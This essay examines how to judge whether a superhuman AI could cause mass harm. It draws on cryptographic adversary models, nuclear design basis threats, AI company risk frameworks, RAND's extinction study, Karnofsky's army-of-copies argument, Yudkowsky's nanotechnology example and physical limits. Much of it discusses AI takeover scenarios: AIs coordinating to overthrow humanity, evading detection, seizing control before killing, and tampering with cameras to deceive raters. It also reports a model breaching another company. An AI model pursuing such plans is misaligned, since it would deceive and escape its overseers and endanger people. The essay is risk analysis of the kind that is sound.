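Cryptographers have long faced opponents whose plans they cannot know. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works. Its users should only have to protect the key, a piece of secret information they can easily change. The mathematician Claude Shannon later expressed the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

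The equivalent for AI is to assume that the AI knows how people monitor it. This is probably realistic, because researchers publish much of their work on monitoring and AI companies train their models on public text. The assumption may overestimate what a particular AI knows, but a safeguard that only works while the AI doesn't know about it could fail without warning.

Shannon also proved, in a 1949 paper, that a cipher called the one-time pad is secure against every possible strategy. A one-bit message shows how it works. A general wants to send 1 for "attack" or 0 for "wait", and the enemy already thinks an attack is 80% likely. The general and a field commander have secretly agreed on a key, 0 or 1, by tossing a fair coin. If the key is 0, the general sends the message unchanged, and if it is 1, the general sends the other value.

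Suppose the enemy intercepts a 0. Either the message was "wait" and the key was 0, which had a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or the message was "attack" and the key was 1, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The probability that the message was "attack" is now 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8, the same as before. The result is the same if the enemy intercepts a 1. The signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever message was sent, so it contains no information about the message. Even a superhuman codebreaker with unlimited computers could do no better than guess "attack" and be right 80% of the time.

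Shannon did not have to list the enemy's strategies, because every strategy has to start from the intercepted signal. His proof requires that the coin is fair, that the key stays secret and that nobody uses the same key twice. If the general used one toss for two orders, the enemy could learn whether the orders were the same by comparing the signals. Most everyday encryption has a weaker guarantee. Cryptographers assume that the attacker has limited computing power and that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve with it. They can then often prove that any practical way of breaking the system would also solve the problem. This proof also covers strategies that nobody has thought of, but only if the problem is that hard.

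### Where the proofs fail

Now suppose the general's clerk takes one second to encrypt "wait" and two seconds to encrypt "attack", and the enemy has a stopwatch. The enemy can now read every order from the timing. Shannon's proof is still correct, but it covers only what someone can learn from the signal itself.

The cryptographer Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that real systems could leak keys in this way. Some devices worked through a secret key one bit at a time and did an extra calculation whenever the bit was 1. Suppose a key has four bits, and each bit takes one millisecond, plus one more if it is a 1. A total of five milliseconds means that the key contains exactly one 1, which narrows the 16 possible keys to four. Real keys are much longer and the timings are noisy, so Kocher combined many measurements. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered a web server's private key over a local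 network by timing its responses. Engineers can prevent such attacks, for example by making a device take the same time for every key, but only after someone has realised that timing can leak information.

An assessor who argues that an AI cannot do something faces the same problem. The argument covers every strategy that uses the channels in the model, but no others. The evolutionary program that turned its circuit into a radio found an omitted channel even though it had no intelligence, and a superhuman AI would probably be much better at finding them than the people who wrote the model. Such arguments are still useful, because an attacker who cannot break the cipher itself has to find a leak, and leaks can be closed. An argument about a sealed computer deserves more confidence than one about an AI that deals with thousands of people, because its model leaves out much less of the world.

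### The attackers a nuclear plant must withstand

Nuclear regulators write a "design basis threat", a rougher method than Shannon's, because nobody can prove a power plant secure in his sense. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines this threat as the attributes and characteristics of potential insiders and outsiders who might attempt theft or sabotage. Plant operators design and evaluate their protection against those adversaries.

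The public version of the US rule, issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the attackers in general terms. It covers their training and determination, the broad types of equipment they might have, help from an insider and attacks on computers. The commission keeps the details secret. Operators have to be ready for any plan such attackers might choose, because the rule doesn't specify one. The commission tests them at least once every three years with mock attacks on the plant.

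A design basis threat also divides responsibility between operators and the government. US rules do not require operators to defend against an attack by an enemy state, which is the government's job, so an attack beyond the design basis may still be possible. The commission strengthened its description of the threat after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which shows that the opponent it describes can be weaker than the real one.

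Regulators can describe human attackers from the record of real ones, but no such record exists for superhuman AI. Unlike human attackers, an AI might also copy itself or become much more skilled during an attack. An adversary model for AI therefore needs a starting date, and anything the AI acquires after that date has to count as part of its plan. Otherwise someone can assume that the AI starts with an army without explaining how it got one.

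### What AI companies count as a danger

AI companies face the same problem when they decide which dangers to test for. OpenAI treats an ability as a "Tracked Category", the kind it follows most closely, only if the risk meets five criteria. The first is that "it must be possible to identify a causal pathway" to severe harm, and the second is that OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The other three are that the harm must be severe, that nobody could have caused it in the same way without advanced AI, and that it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria.

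The pathway criterion is useful because, without some idea of how harm would come about, OpenAI could not know what to test and might give anyone's worst fear as much attention as a well-understood danger. But a danger that nobody has described automatically fails the criterion. OpenAI has a second list, Research Categories, for abilities that don't yet meet the criteria. It includes dangers that someone has already named, such as a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown.

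OpenAI applies the criterion loosely in one case. It tracks self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". The pathway leads from better AI research to more capable AI and then to harms that the company doesn't specify. This looseness is sensible because such an AI might find routes to harm that no person has thought of. A "causal pathway" therefore need not be a complete plan.

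Anthropic has no explicit rule that someone must identify a pathway before a danger counts, but in practice it still works mainly from "threat models", which it defines as the specific ways that models might pose threats. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, requires it to publish its criteria for choosing which threats to assess. Its threshold for automated research is broader. Anthropic warns that AI research alone could speed up progress until all the listed threats "(and more)" develop very quickly. It recommends that the developer of any system that crosses this threshold make a strong argument that the AI has no dangerous goals or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Such an argument would have to cover unnamed routes as well as named ones. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following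 it unilaterally.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in 2025, starts from named risks, which Chin lists as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The code defines risk modelling as a process for "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". So the pathway comes after the risk is named and isn't needed to name it. To select risks outside the list, companies consider features such as high speed, knock-on effects and harm that is difficult to reverse, although somebody still has to think of each risk.

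| Framework | Must someone identify a pathway first? | What calls for stronger safeguards | What could cover undescribed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes, for Tracked Categories | "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds | Regular reviews and the self-improvement category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No explicit rule, but the risk must be "foreseeable and material" | Capability tiers for most named risks | Broad tiers for loss of control |
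| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No explicit rule | Thresholds for capability and use | The automated research threshold and the recommended safety argument |
| EU code of practice | No | Capability tiers that each company defines | A search for further risks by their features |

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control come closest to an adversary model for AI. The highest tier describes a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, avoids detection and can gain resources "against active countermeasures". The description does not include a plan. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and the tiers include no figures for money, copies or time.

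OpenAI's response to Astra, the first model to reach a Critical threshold, shows how a company can act on a model's abilities before anyone has identified a plan to use them for harm. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had critical abilities in cybersecurity. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra and paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes these measures, says that OpenAI's largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. The measures had become more urgent after an OpenAI model breached another company, Hugging Face. On September 3, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026)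 confirmed that the model met the threshold.

Nobody had to predict which computers Astra would attack. The rule "act unless you can rule it out" puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense when a mistake could be very harmful. But the rule becomes harder to apply as models improve. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If a company can never rule a threshold out, the threshold no longer distinguishes one model from another, and safety depends entirely on the safeguards.

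These rules may soon change. In its May governance framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were reaching the critical levels it had imagined there, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The September release still used the existing Critical threshold.

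### A template for the claim

The entries below describe an invented case. The numbers are there to make the question definite and are not estimates of any real system.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years |
| Starting date | January 1, 2030 |
| Skills | Better than the best humans at research, programming, planning and persuasion |
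| Copies and speed | 10,000 copies, each ten times as fast as a person at mental work |
| Access | The internet, through a connection that people monitor; no direct control of machinery |
| Knowledge | Knows how its safeguards work, but not the passwords or keys |
| Money | $10 million |
| Allies | None at the start; it may hire people or persuade them to help |
| Time before detection | 30 days |
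| Defenders | Can shut down the data centre and have their own AI, one generation older |
| Motive | Assumed here and estimated separately |
| Plan and route | Left open |

The question is now how likely an AI with these means would be to succeed if it tried to cause this harm. Two people who still disagree about the answer can look for which entry they disagree about. One may think that 30 days is far too long, and the other that the older AI would be no help to the defenders. They can also change one entry at a time. If they change the harm to loss of control, the AI may not need to kill anyone. If they change it to extinction, the AI also has to reach the last survivors, and five years may be too short.

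Filling in the template twice, once for a weaker AI and once for a stronger one, is useful if the harm and the defenders stay the same. The stronger AI can do anything the weaker one can, since it can leave its extra means unused. One workable plan for the weaker AI therefore shows that both are dangerous, and a limit that stops every plan of the stronger AI also stops the weaker one.

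## Showing that a danger is possible with one workable plan

One workable plan is enough to prove that the invented AI in the template could cause the harm. Proving that it couldn't requires showing that every plan open to it would fail. Even a thousand failed plans don't settle the question unless they cover everything the AI could try, because another plan may still work.

One example from mathematics is Leonhard Euler's 1769 conjecture that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can never add up to another fifth power. Nobody found an exception until 1966, when Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found one by computer: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can check this with a calculator, and it disproves the conjecture no matter how many people had looked for an exception and failed.

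Nobody can check a plan for the real world so conclusively. Suppose a plan has five steps, and each has a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The whole plan then works with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least one plan works cannot be lower than that, because this plan is one of them:

P(some plan works) ≥ P(this plan works)

That is why an argument from a single example gives a lower bound on the chance that at least one plan would work. A second plan with the same chance raises the total to about 83% if the two would fail for unrelated reasons, but it adds little if both depend on the same doubtful step. The example can also use only the means the adversary model allows.

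### Whether a recipe exists and whether an AI could find it

Nielsen's questions to his all-knowing oracle split "some plan could succeed" into two parts. The first is whether a recipe for ruin exists, which depends on physics and present technology, not on AI. The second is whether an AI could discover it. People who find talk of godlike machines ridiculous have a reason to doubt the second part, but they often doubt the first for the same reason.

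Nielsen asks increasingly strange versions of the first question. After the bright teenager with $10,000, he asks whether an arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons could destroy the world, and then whether a single electron could. He once asked on Twitter what would happen if an electron with an absurdly high energy hit the Earth, and even people with relevant expertise in physics disagreed.

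A process that spreads can cause great destruction without a large source of energy, so the small amount of energy in a few particles at ordinary energies doesn't show that they are harmless. Ice-nine, a fictional form of water, would freeze the oceans by rearranging their molecules into another form with similar energy. Nielsen also gives a real example. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and the oxygen very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. This happened slowly and by accident, so it is poor evidence that anyone could do something similar on purpose, but it does refute the claim that great destruction always takes a great deal of energy.

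None of this shows that a recipe for ruin is within anyone's reach today. Many faster-than-light ships in science fiction sound plausible but would cause severe problems in the actual universe. Nielsen warns that a story about ruin can also be compelling but false.

A plan that people have already worked out settles both oracle questions, because it shows that the recipe exists and that an AI at least as capable as people could find or read it. If the plan has a gap that only a superhuman mind could fill, both questions remain open.

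### One story is enough to reject a design

Some AI safety researchers use the same logic. Anyone who calls a training method safe is claiming that no sequence of events leads from it to disaster. Paul Christiano tests such claims by looking for one plausible story in which the method fails. He described this approach in 2021, when he was trying to rule out AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction.

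In one of Christiano's examples, an AI watches the world through cameras and predicts what they will show after each action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans that lead to highly rated ones. In his story of how this could fail, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do, and it gets the best ratings by tampering with the cameras so that people see a pleasant fiction. Christiano doesn't know whether this would happen in practice, but he rejects the method because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world.

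He then adds detail to a story to see whether it still makes sense. One of his stories relied on an AI that modelled the world atom by atom. This turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the model would be part of the world it had to simulate. That ruled out the story, but a version with a less detailed model soon showed the same problem with the method. He thought he had a 25–50% chance of eventually finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure.

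Christiano treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. This standard makes sense for a designer, because a false alarm only means more work on the design, but it is too lenient for proving that a danger exists. A plausible story about mass death shows only that nobody has yet established that we are safe. Showing that an AI could do what the story describes would require evidence that each step works, and not seeing why a step would fail is fairly weak evidence when the step involves technology that nobody has built.

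### RAND looks for a counterexample

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, summarised it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, May 2025). The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then looked for a counterexample, a scenario in which an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. They did not consider whether any AI would try.

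The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. The full report's conclusions, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025), are less reassuring than the hypothesis.

| Route | Could AI use it to cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | RAND found "no plausible way" | People are too numerous and dispersed, even for all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads |
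| Pathogens | RAND could not rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Climate change from ordinary emissions | No | People would move to places that stayed habitable, such as the poles |
| Climate change from much more potent gases | The gases are "a true extinction threat", but how AI would contribute is unclear | Someone would have to produce them on an industrial scale without being stopped |

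Extinction is a very demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 3,000 people out of 8.3 billion, a disaster would have to kill about 99.99996% of humanity. Even without causing extinction, a nuclear war could cause mass death, and Vermeer says it would be cataclysmic.

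The number of survivors isn't enough to answer the question either. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review from 2025, notes that for extinction, a catastrophe would have to leave any remaining people unable to support themselves or reproduce. A few hundred thousand survivors might or might not be able to do both, depending on where they are and what still works. RAND's researchers acknowledge, in passages that The Sociable quotes, that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

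They also acknowledge that a capable attacker might combine several methods. This weakens any conclusion drawn from the verdicts one at a time. If two unrelated disasters each spared 1% of people, only one person in 10,000 would survive both. So three routes that each fall short could be enough together.

The strangest result is about potent gases. RAND's researchers call it "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but they don't see how AI would be instrumental in it. In Nielsen's terms, they came close to showing that a recipe exists but could not connect it to an AI. Scientific American's subheading, which says that a little maths shows extinction "wouldn't be that easy", is a fair summary of the findings but a much weaker claim than the hypothesis. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that an AI would need four capabilities to carry one out, including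 control of the relevant physical systems.

The hypothesis is also hard to refute because of how RAND worded it. If only a superhuman mind could think of a plan, nobody at RAND could describe it, so the hypothesis would remain true even if an AI could kill everyone. It would also remain true if someone described a scenario with an even chance of success, because that isn't conclusive. Vermeer justifies the hypothesis with a much broader claim, that people are too adaptable and dispersed for AI to wipe them out with any tools it might have. To support that claim, the team would need an argument that applies to every tool, but they studied three kinds.

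Vermeer ends by rejecting a shutdown of AI development, because people want the benefits of AI and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. That is a judgement about which risks are worth taking, so someone could accept all of RAND's verdicts and still disagree. His other recommendations are easier to accept, because fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the potent gases and better pandemic surveillance would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person.

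### The reply that control could come first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, published a reply the following month, objecting that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three fields. By picking the routes themselves, the researchers were in effect predicting what something much smarter than them would choose.

The Observatory's other objection is that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone they want to rule. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of about 9 million. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then use any means to cause extinction and take as long as it liked.

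Rotterdam is weak evidence for how few deaths can force a surrender. German troops were already fighting inside the country and the threat of more bombing was credible, so the deaths of 0.01% of the population don't account for most of what made the Dutch surrender. London and Leningrad suffered many more deaths without giving in. But the point about order is a good one. RAND's main obstacle for pathogens was that some communities would isolate themselves, and isolation protects people much less from an opponent that has unlimited time and faces no resistance. The survivors in Vermeer's calculation would be safe only if the AI could not attack them later.

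The argument makes the killing easier to explain, but it now requires an explanation of how the AI gains control. One reader complained that the Observatory's reply gave no concrete example, and asked whether it shouldn't first have cited a counterexample, meaning a strategy an AI could use. The reader also accused the Observatory of shifting its claim from extinction to loss of control. The demand for an example is fair, because the Observatory did assert that AI may well cause human extinction. But it is a poor answer to the Observatory's criticism that RAND checked three routes and drew a conclusion about all possible routes, because the Observatory can make that criticism without naming a fourth.

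RAND makes a good case that nuclear weapons alone would leave survivors, but the Observatory argues well that this leaves most of the question open. Neither has proved its larger claim. The sceptics' own scenario with the potent gases comes closest to the counterexample that the reader wanted.

### An army of ordinary minds

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a lower-bound argument that human-level AIs could defeat us by outnumbering us. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his endpoint is broader than RAND's.

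Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer could use the computing power that trained an AI to run many copies of it. Karnofsky assumes that an AI able to do anything a person can do from a computer arrives around 2036. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that its developer could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The AIs could then earn money, pay for more computers and run more copies.

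Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are, who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore also about AIs without bodies. People might try to switch off the servers, but he expects such a large population of AIs to find a way to protect itself, for example with the help of human allies. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he doubts that rival companies' AIs would restrain one another.

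All this depends on his stated premise that the AIs "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"* objects that this assumes the AIs can coordinate fluidly, perhaps superhumanly, across their whole population. Copies of one AI would probably coordinate more easily than a human army, since they have the same training and may have the same goals. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem show that AIs can already work together in large numbers. But several hundred million is tens of thousands of times as many, and nobody was trying to stop those agents.

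Another analysis, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, questions whether people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who appeared within about a year, and whether those workers would be much use outside certain sectors. Its author still finds an AI takeover plausible, and thinks Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't really need such large numbers. That may help the argument, because a date earlier than 2036 now looks likely. Karnofsky notes that a later date would mean more copies, so an earlier one should mean fewer.

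Karnofsky makes a strong case that human-level AIs could acquire a huge workforce and a lot of money. Whether they could then defeat humanity is much less certain. He gives examples of how they might do it but says these are speculative, so his argument for this step depends mostly on the comparison with people on another planet.

### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

Yudkowsky's best-known example requires much more of the AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he claims that a sufficiently powerful AI with a reasonable connection to the outside world could easily gain overwhelming capabilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. He illustrates this with nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. He chose it because people had already analysed in some detail what such machines should at least be able to do, and he considers those lower bounds "sufficient to carry the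 point". An AI smarter than he is might find a better method.

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by the blogger titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, examines whether the example is plausible. It follows a small group of researchers who set out in the early 2000s to assemble diamond-like structures from individual atoms and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. One of their studies simulated two designs for a tool that would place just two carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and the better design failed four times out of five. A later paper claimed that this design worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

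Only one team in the collaboration did experiments. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, abandoned the work on diamond after ten months. The surface was so hard to image that nobody could have told whether an attempt had succeeded. The team had some success with silicon instead, but the wider project seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing those two carbon atoms.

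titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Moriarty told titotal that we are "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. Yudkowsky wrongly guessed in 1999 that the technology would arrive by 2010.

Most of this evidence is about human researchers, as several commenters pointed out. A superhuman AI might solve in a month what they could not solve in ten years. titotal replies that the AI would still have to wait for laboratory work. An AI learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but a good simulation in quantum chemistry can take days or weeks, and then somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and repair the equipment. AI has become much better at mathematics and programming since then, which should help with the simulations, but probably less with a surface that nobody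 can image.

titotal has not shown that the plan would fail, and says so. It is very hard to prove that a technology will never work unless it breaks the laws of physics. But Yudkowsky was the one using nanotechnology as a lower bound, so he needs some assurance that it works and that an AI could develop it in time. Until someone provides this, the example shows only that physics may permit such a plan. In titotal's words, "not proven to be impossible" does not mean "inevitable".

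### Why ordinary means make a stronger example

Nanotechnology would give an AI far more power than a large workforce would, but it is the weaker example. A plan that relies on a missing discovery succeeds only if the AI makes the discovery and the plan then works, so its chance of success is the product of those two chances. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 10% chance of developing nanotechnology in time and would then win 90% of the time. This plan shows only that the AI's overall chance of winning is at least 9%. A much less impressive plan that relies on known means and works 20% of the time raises that lower bound to 20%.

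A plan that uses only ordinary means is also easier to check. An economist can judge whether AIs could earn as much money as the plan needs, and a soldier can say what it takes to hold territory. If the plan relies on superhuman insight, experts have to judge a step that nobody understands, and whoever is defending the plan can always answer their doubts by assuming a cleverer AI.

An ordinary example also applies to more opponents, including superhuman AIs and perhaps groups of people with enough obedient AIs. In the talk *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence gives, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He says a rogue AI is only one way for this to go wrong, and he thinks people who find rogue AI implausible have mistakenly dismissed the whole danger for that reason.

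Critics can ask what the AI adds to an ordinary example. RAND ran into this problem with the potent gases. A good example has to rely on abilities that people can recognise and still explain why nobody has already carried out the plan. Karnofsky's explanation is the number of AI copies, which no human group could match.

### What is left when an example fails

Commenters on titotal's post argued over how much a refuted example should matter. One imagined a passenger, Alice, who keeps saying a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. An expert in steel and thermodynamics shows that the boilers are fine. Alice then says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She could still be right, but the commenter thought people should now be at least slightly less confident that the ship will sink.

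Another commenter replied that the original theory was sabotage, and that an exploding boiler was just one possible answer to people who kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. The first side reasonably responded that if the people who fear a saboteur offer the ten clearest ways to sink the ship and none of them would work, everyone's confidence should fall somewhat, so each failure should lower it by a smaller amount.

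How much confidence in the danger should fall when an example is refuted depends on where that confidence came from. Someone who expects a superhuman AI to win because stronger players usually win in rich domains still has that reason if the nanotechnology example fails, but someone who was convinced by the example has to rely on the next best one. If the best plan had a 59% chance of working and the next best has 20%, refuting the best one lowers the minimum chance that some plan works from 59% to 20%. The true chance could still be higher than either figure.

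Ruling out an example can also change what kind of danger remains. One commenter thought that nanotechnology was essential to the scenario in which everyone dies with no warning. Without it, an AI would have to build and maintain factories, power stations and supply chains before it could do without people, which would give people more time to notice. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky often says his case doesn't depend on nanotechnology. Both can be correct, because an AI might still be able to take over slowly even if it couldn't do so suddenly. But an assessor would then have to change the template to include a longer preparation and more opportunities for the defenders.

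Yudkowsky and Soares have since made their argument less dependent on any one technology. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the website of their 2025 book, they describe the technologies in the book's story as speculative. They consider it an "easier call" that a superintelligence's technology would run close to the physical limits. Refuting a single example would not refute this version of the argument, but it no longer includes a workable plan. To judge it, we would need to know where those limits lie and how quickly an AI could approach them. This makes titotal's objection about slow experiments more important, because it applies to every new technology that an AI would have to build and test.

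## Finding limits that every plan would meet

A limit that applies to every plan also applies to plans that nobody has thought of. For example, if two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. Each domino covers one square of each colour, but the removed corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Even a superhuman AI could not find an arrangement that works, because none exists.

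An upper-bound argument applies the same reasoning to harm. If every plan has to satisfy a common requirement, the chance that at least one plan works cannot be higher than the chance that the AI meets the requirement:

P(some plan works) ≤ P(requirement met)

Suppose every plan open to the invented AI in the template needed 60 days without detection, and the AI had a 10% chance of staying hidden that long. Even with a million plans, its chance of success would be at most 10%. The argument fails if the AI can get past the limit more easily than people think, or if some plan doesn't need what the limit restricts.

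### From physical law to human cooperation

The limits in the table run roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

| Limit | Example | What an AI could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | No signal travels faster than light | Nothing, except choose plans that the law allows |
| Proved limits of computation | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Settle for answers in the cases that matter |
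| Conjectured limits of computation | Some puzzles seem to have no fast method of solution | Find a faster method, or avoid the puzzle |
| Unpredictability | Nobody can forecast the weather months ahead | Watch what happens and adjust |
| Experiment and data | No theory reveals how a particular body works | Design better experiments and run more of them at once |
| Materials and time | Somebody has to build the factory | Take over existing machinery, or start earlier |
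| Secrecy | Large projects leave traces | Make the project look legitimate, or leave people unable to respond |
| Human cooperation | People run the power stations | Pay, persuade or deceive them, or replace them with machines |

Physical laws are the most reliable limits, but they often allow too much to keep anyone safe. Light could reach the far side of the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second, so its speed hardly restricts a plan confined to this planet. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, the 20 watts that a human brain uses could power nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, so this law allows machines to think much faster than people.

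Intelligence has a theoretical upper limit. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe an ideal agent that would do best on average across all the tasks a computer could pose. No computer can run this agent, but its mathematics shows, for example, how much any agent could learn from a given amount of data. They conclude that even a superintelligence might never be able to reshape matter at will with tiny robots, but they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence. The theoretical limit does not rule out what they count as superintelligence, a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

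AI could also stop improving long before it reached that limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and that the best possible neural network may fall far short of what its computing power permits. A shortage of training data could also limit AI. These limits are weaker grounds for an upper bound, because a new kind of chip or program could remove them.

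### When a computing problem turns out to be easier

A limit on computation is certain only if it has been proved. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and greater intelligence cannot change that. Many other limits are conjectures, such as how hard it is to determine whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Trying every combination for a formula with n variables takes up to 2ⁿ checks. With 100 variables, a computer that made a billion billion checks a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all.

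The exponential time hypothesis stated that the time needed in the worst cases must grow exponentially with n, whatever method the computer uses. Researchers relied on it to argue that many other problems were hard too. The hypothesis is false, as Cook explained in October (*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both posted refutations, and a simpler one followed within about a month (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

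The refutation does not provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem, or settle whether every puzzle with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Nielsen expected even a superintelligence to find some of these puzzles intractable, "absent very unexpected changes", and he may still be right. But anyone who had used the hypothesis to argue for a limit on AI would now need another reason for that limit.

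The assumptions behind everyday encryption may not all hold either. Willison (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude found cryptographic weaknesses during a project that cost $100,000 in computing fees. Even a problem that really is hard limits only the plans that have to solve it.

Unpredictability also limits some plans more than others. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰. This seriously limits a plan that must predict everything in advance. But an AI that can observe the results of its actions could adjust its plan as it goes, just as a sailor can cross an ocean without a forecast for the whole voyage by adjusting the sails when the wind changes.

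### Where thinking has to wait for the world

Nielsen sorts the obstacles to discovery into three barriers. The intellectual barrier is the difficulty of having the right idea, such as a design that is easy to check but hard to find. The resource barrier is the money and equipment a discovery needs. The experimental barrier is the need to observe certain facts. For example, physicists have the basic equation for the particles in water, but as far as Nielsen knew in 2023, decades of studying water from first principles had not enabled them to derive the equations that describe how it flows. He expects that a superintelligence would make many such deductions, which would lower the experimental barrier in some fields without removing it.

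In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps, much as economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to production. An air force with no planes left gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from a cleverer scientist. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from humans, and physical laws.

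Amodei rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a system bacteria use to defend themselves, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Better thinking could have shortened that delay, and Amodei estimates that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He expects a superintelligence to find ways around many of the other limits over time, for example by inventing an experiment on cells to replace a slower one on animals.

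One of the five limits in Amodei's essay is constraints from humans, which include laws such as the rules for clinical trials. The essay, which is mainly about the benefits of AI, assumes that an AI with good values would respect these laws, but a hostile AI might not. An assessor of harm should therefore count the time cells take to grow but not the time a regulator takes to approve a treatment, unless the regulator can stop the AI.

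*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI has already absorbed most recorded human knowledge, and that no AI could gather enough new data without people and their instruments. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could learn everything by thinking, but a weaker reason to think it could not learn what it needs. The AI could direct the people and instruments, as Amodei expects AI to do in biology.

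Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts the experimental limit into a mathematical model. A researcher repeatedly chooses an idea to test. With probability β the researcher picks the best one available, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are productive, the chance that a test succeeds is

β + (1 − β)r

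Suppose 1% of ideas are productive. A superintelligent researcher with β = 0.9 then succeeds in about 90% of tests, and an ordinary one with β = 0.1 in about 11%, so the superintelligent researcher is roughly eight times as fast. However rare productive ideas become, it can never be more than nine times as fast (0.9/0.1). If each test takes a week, even a perfect researcher needs 20 weeks to make 20 discoveries that each depend on the one before, which is far longer than the 30 days before detection in the template.

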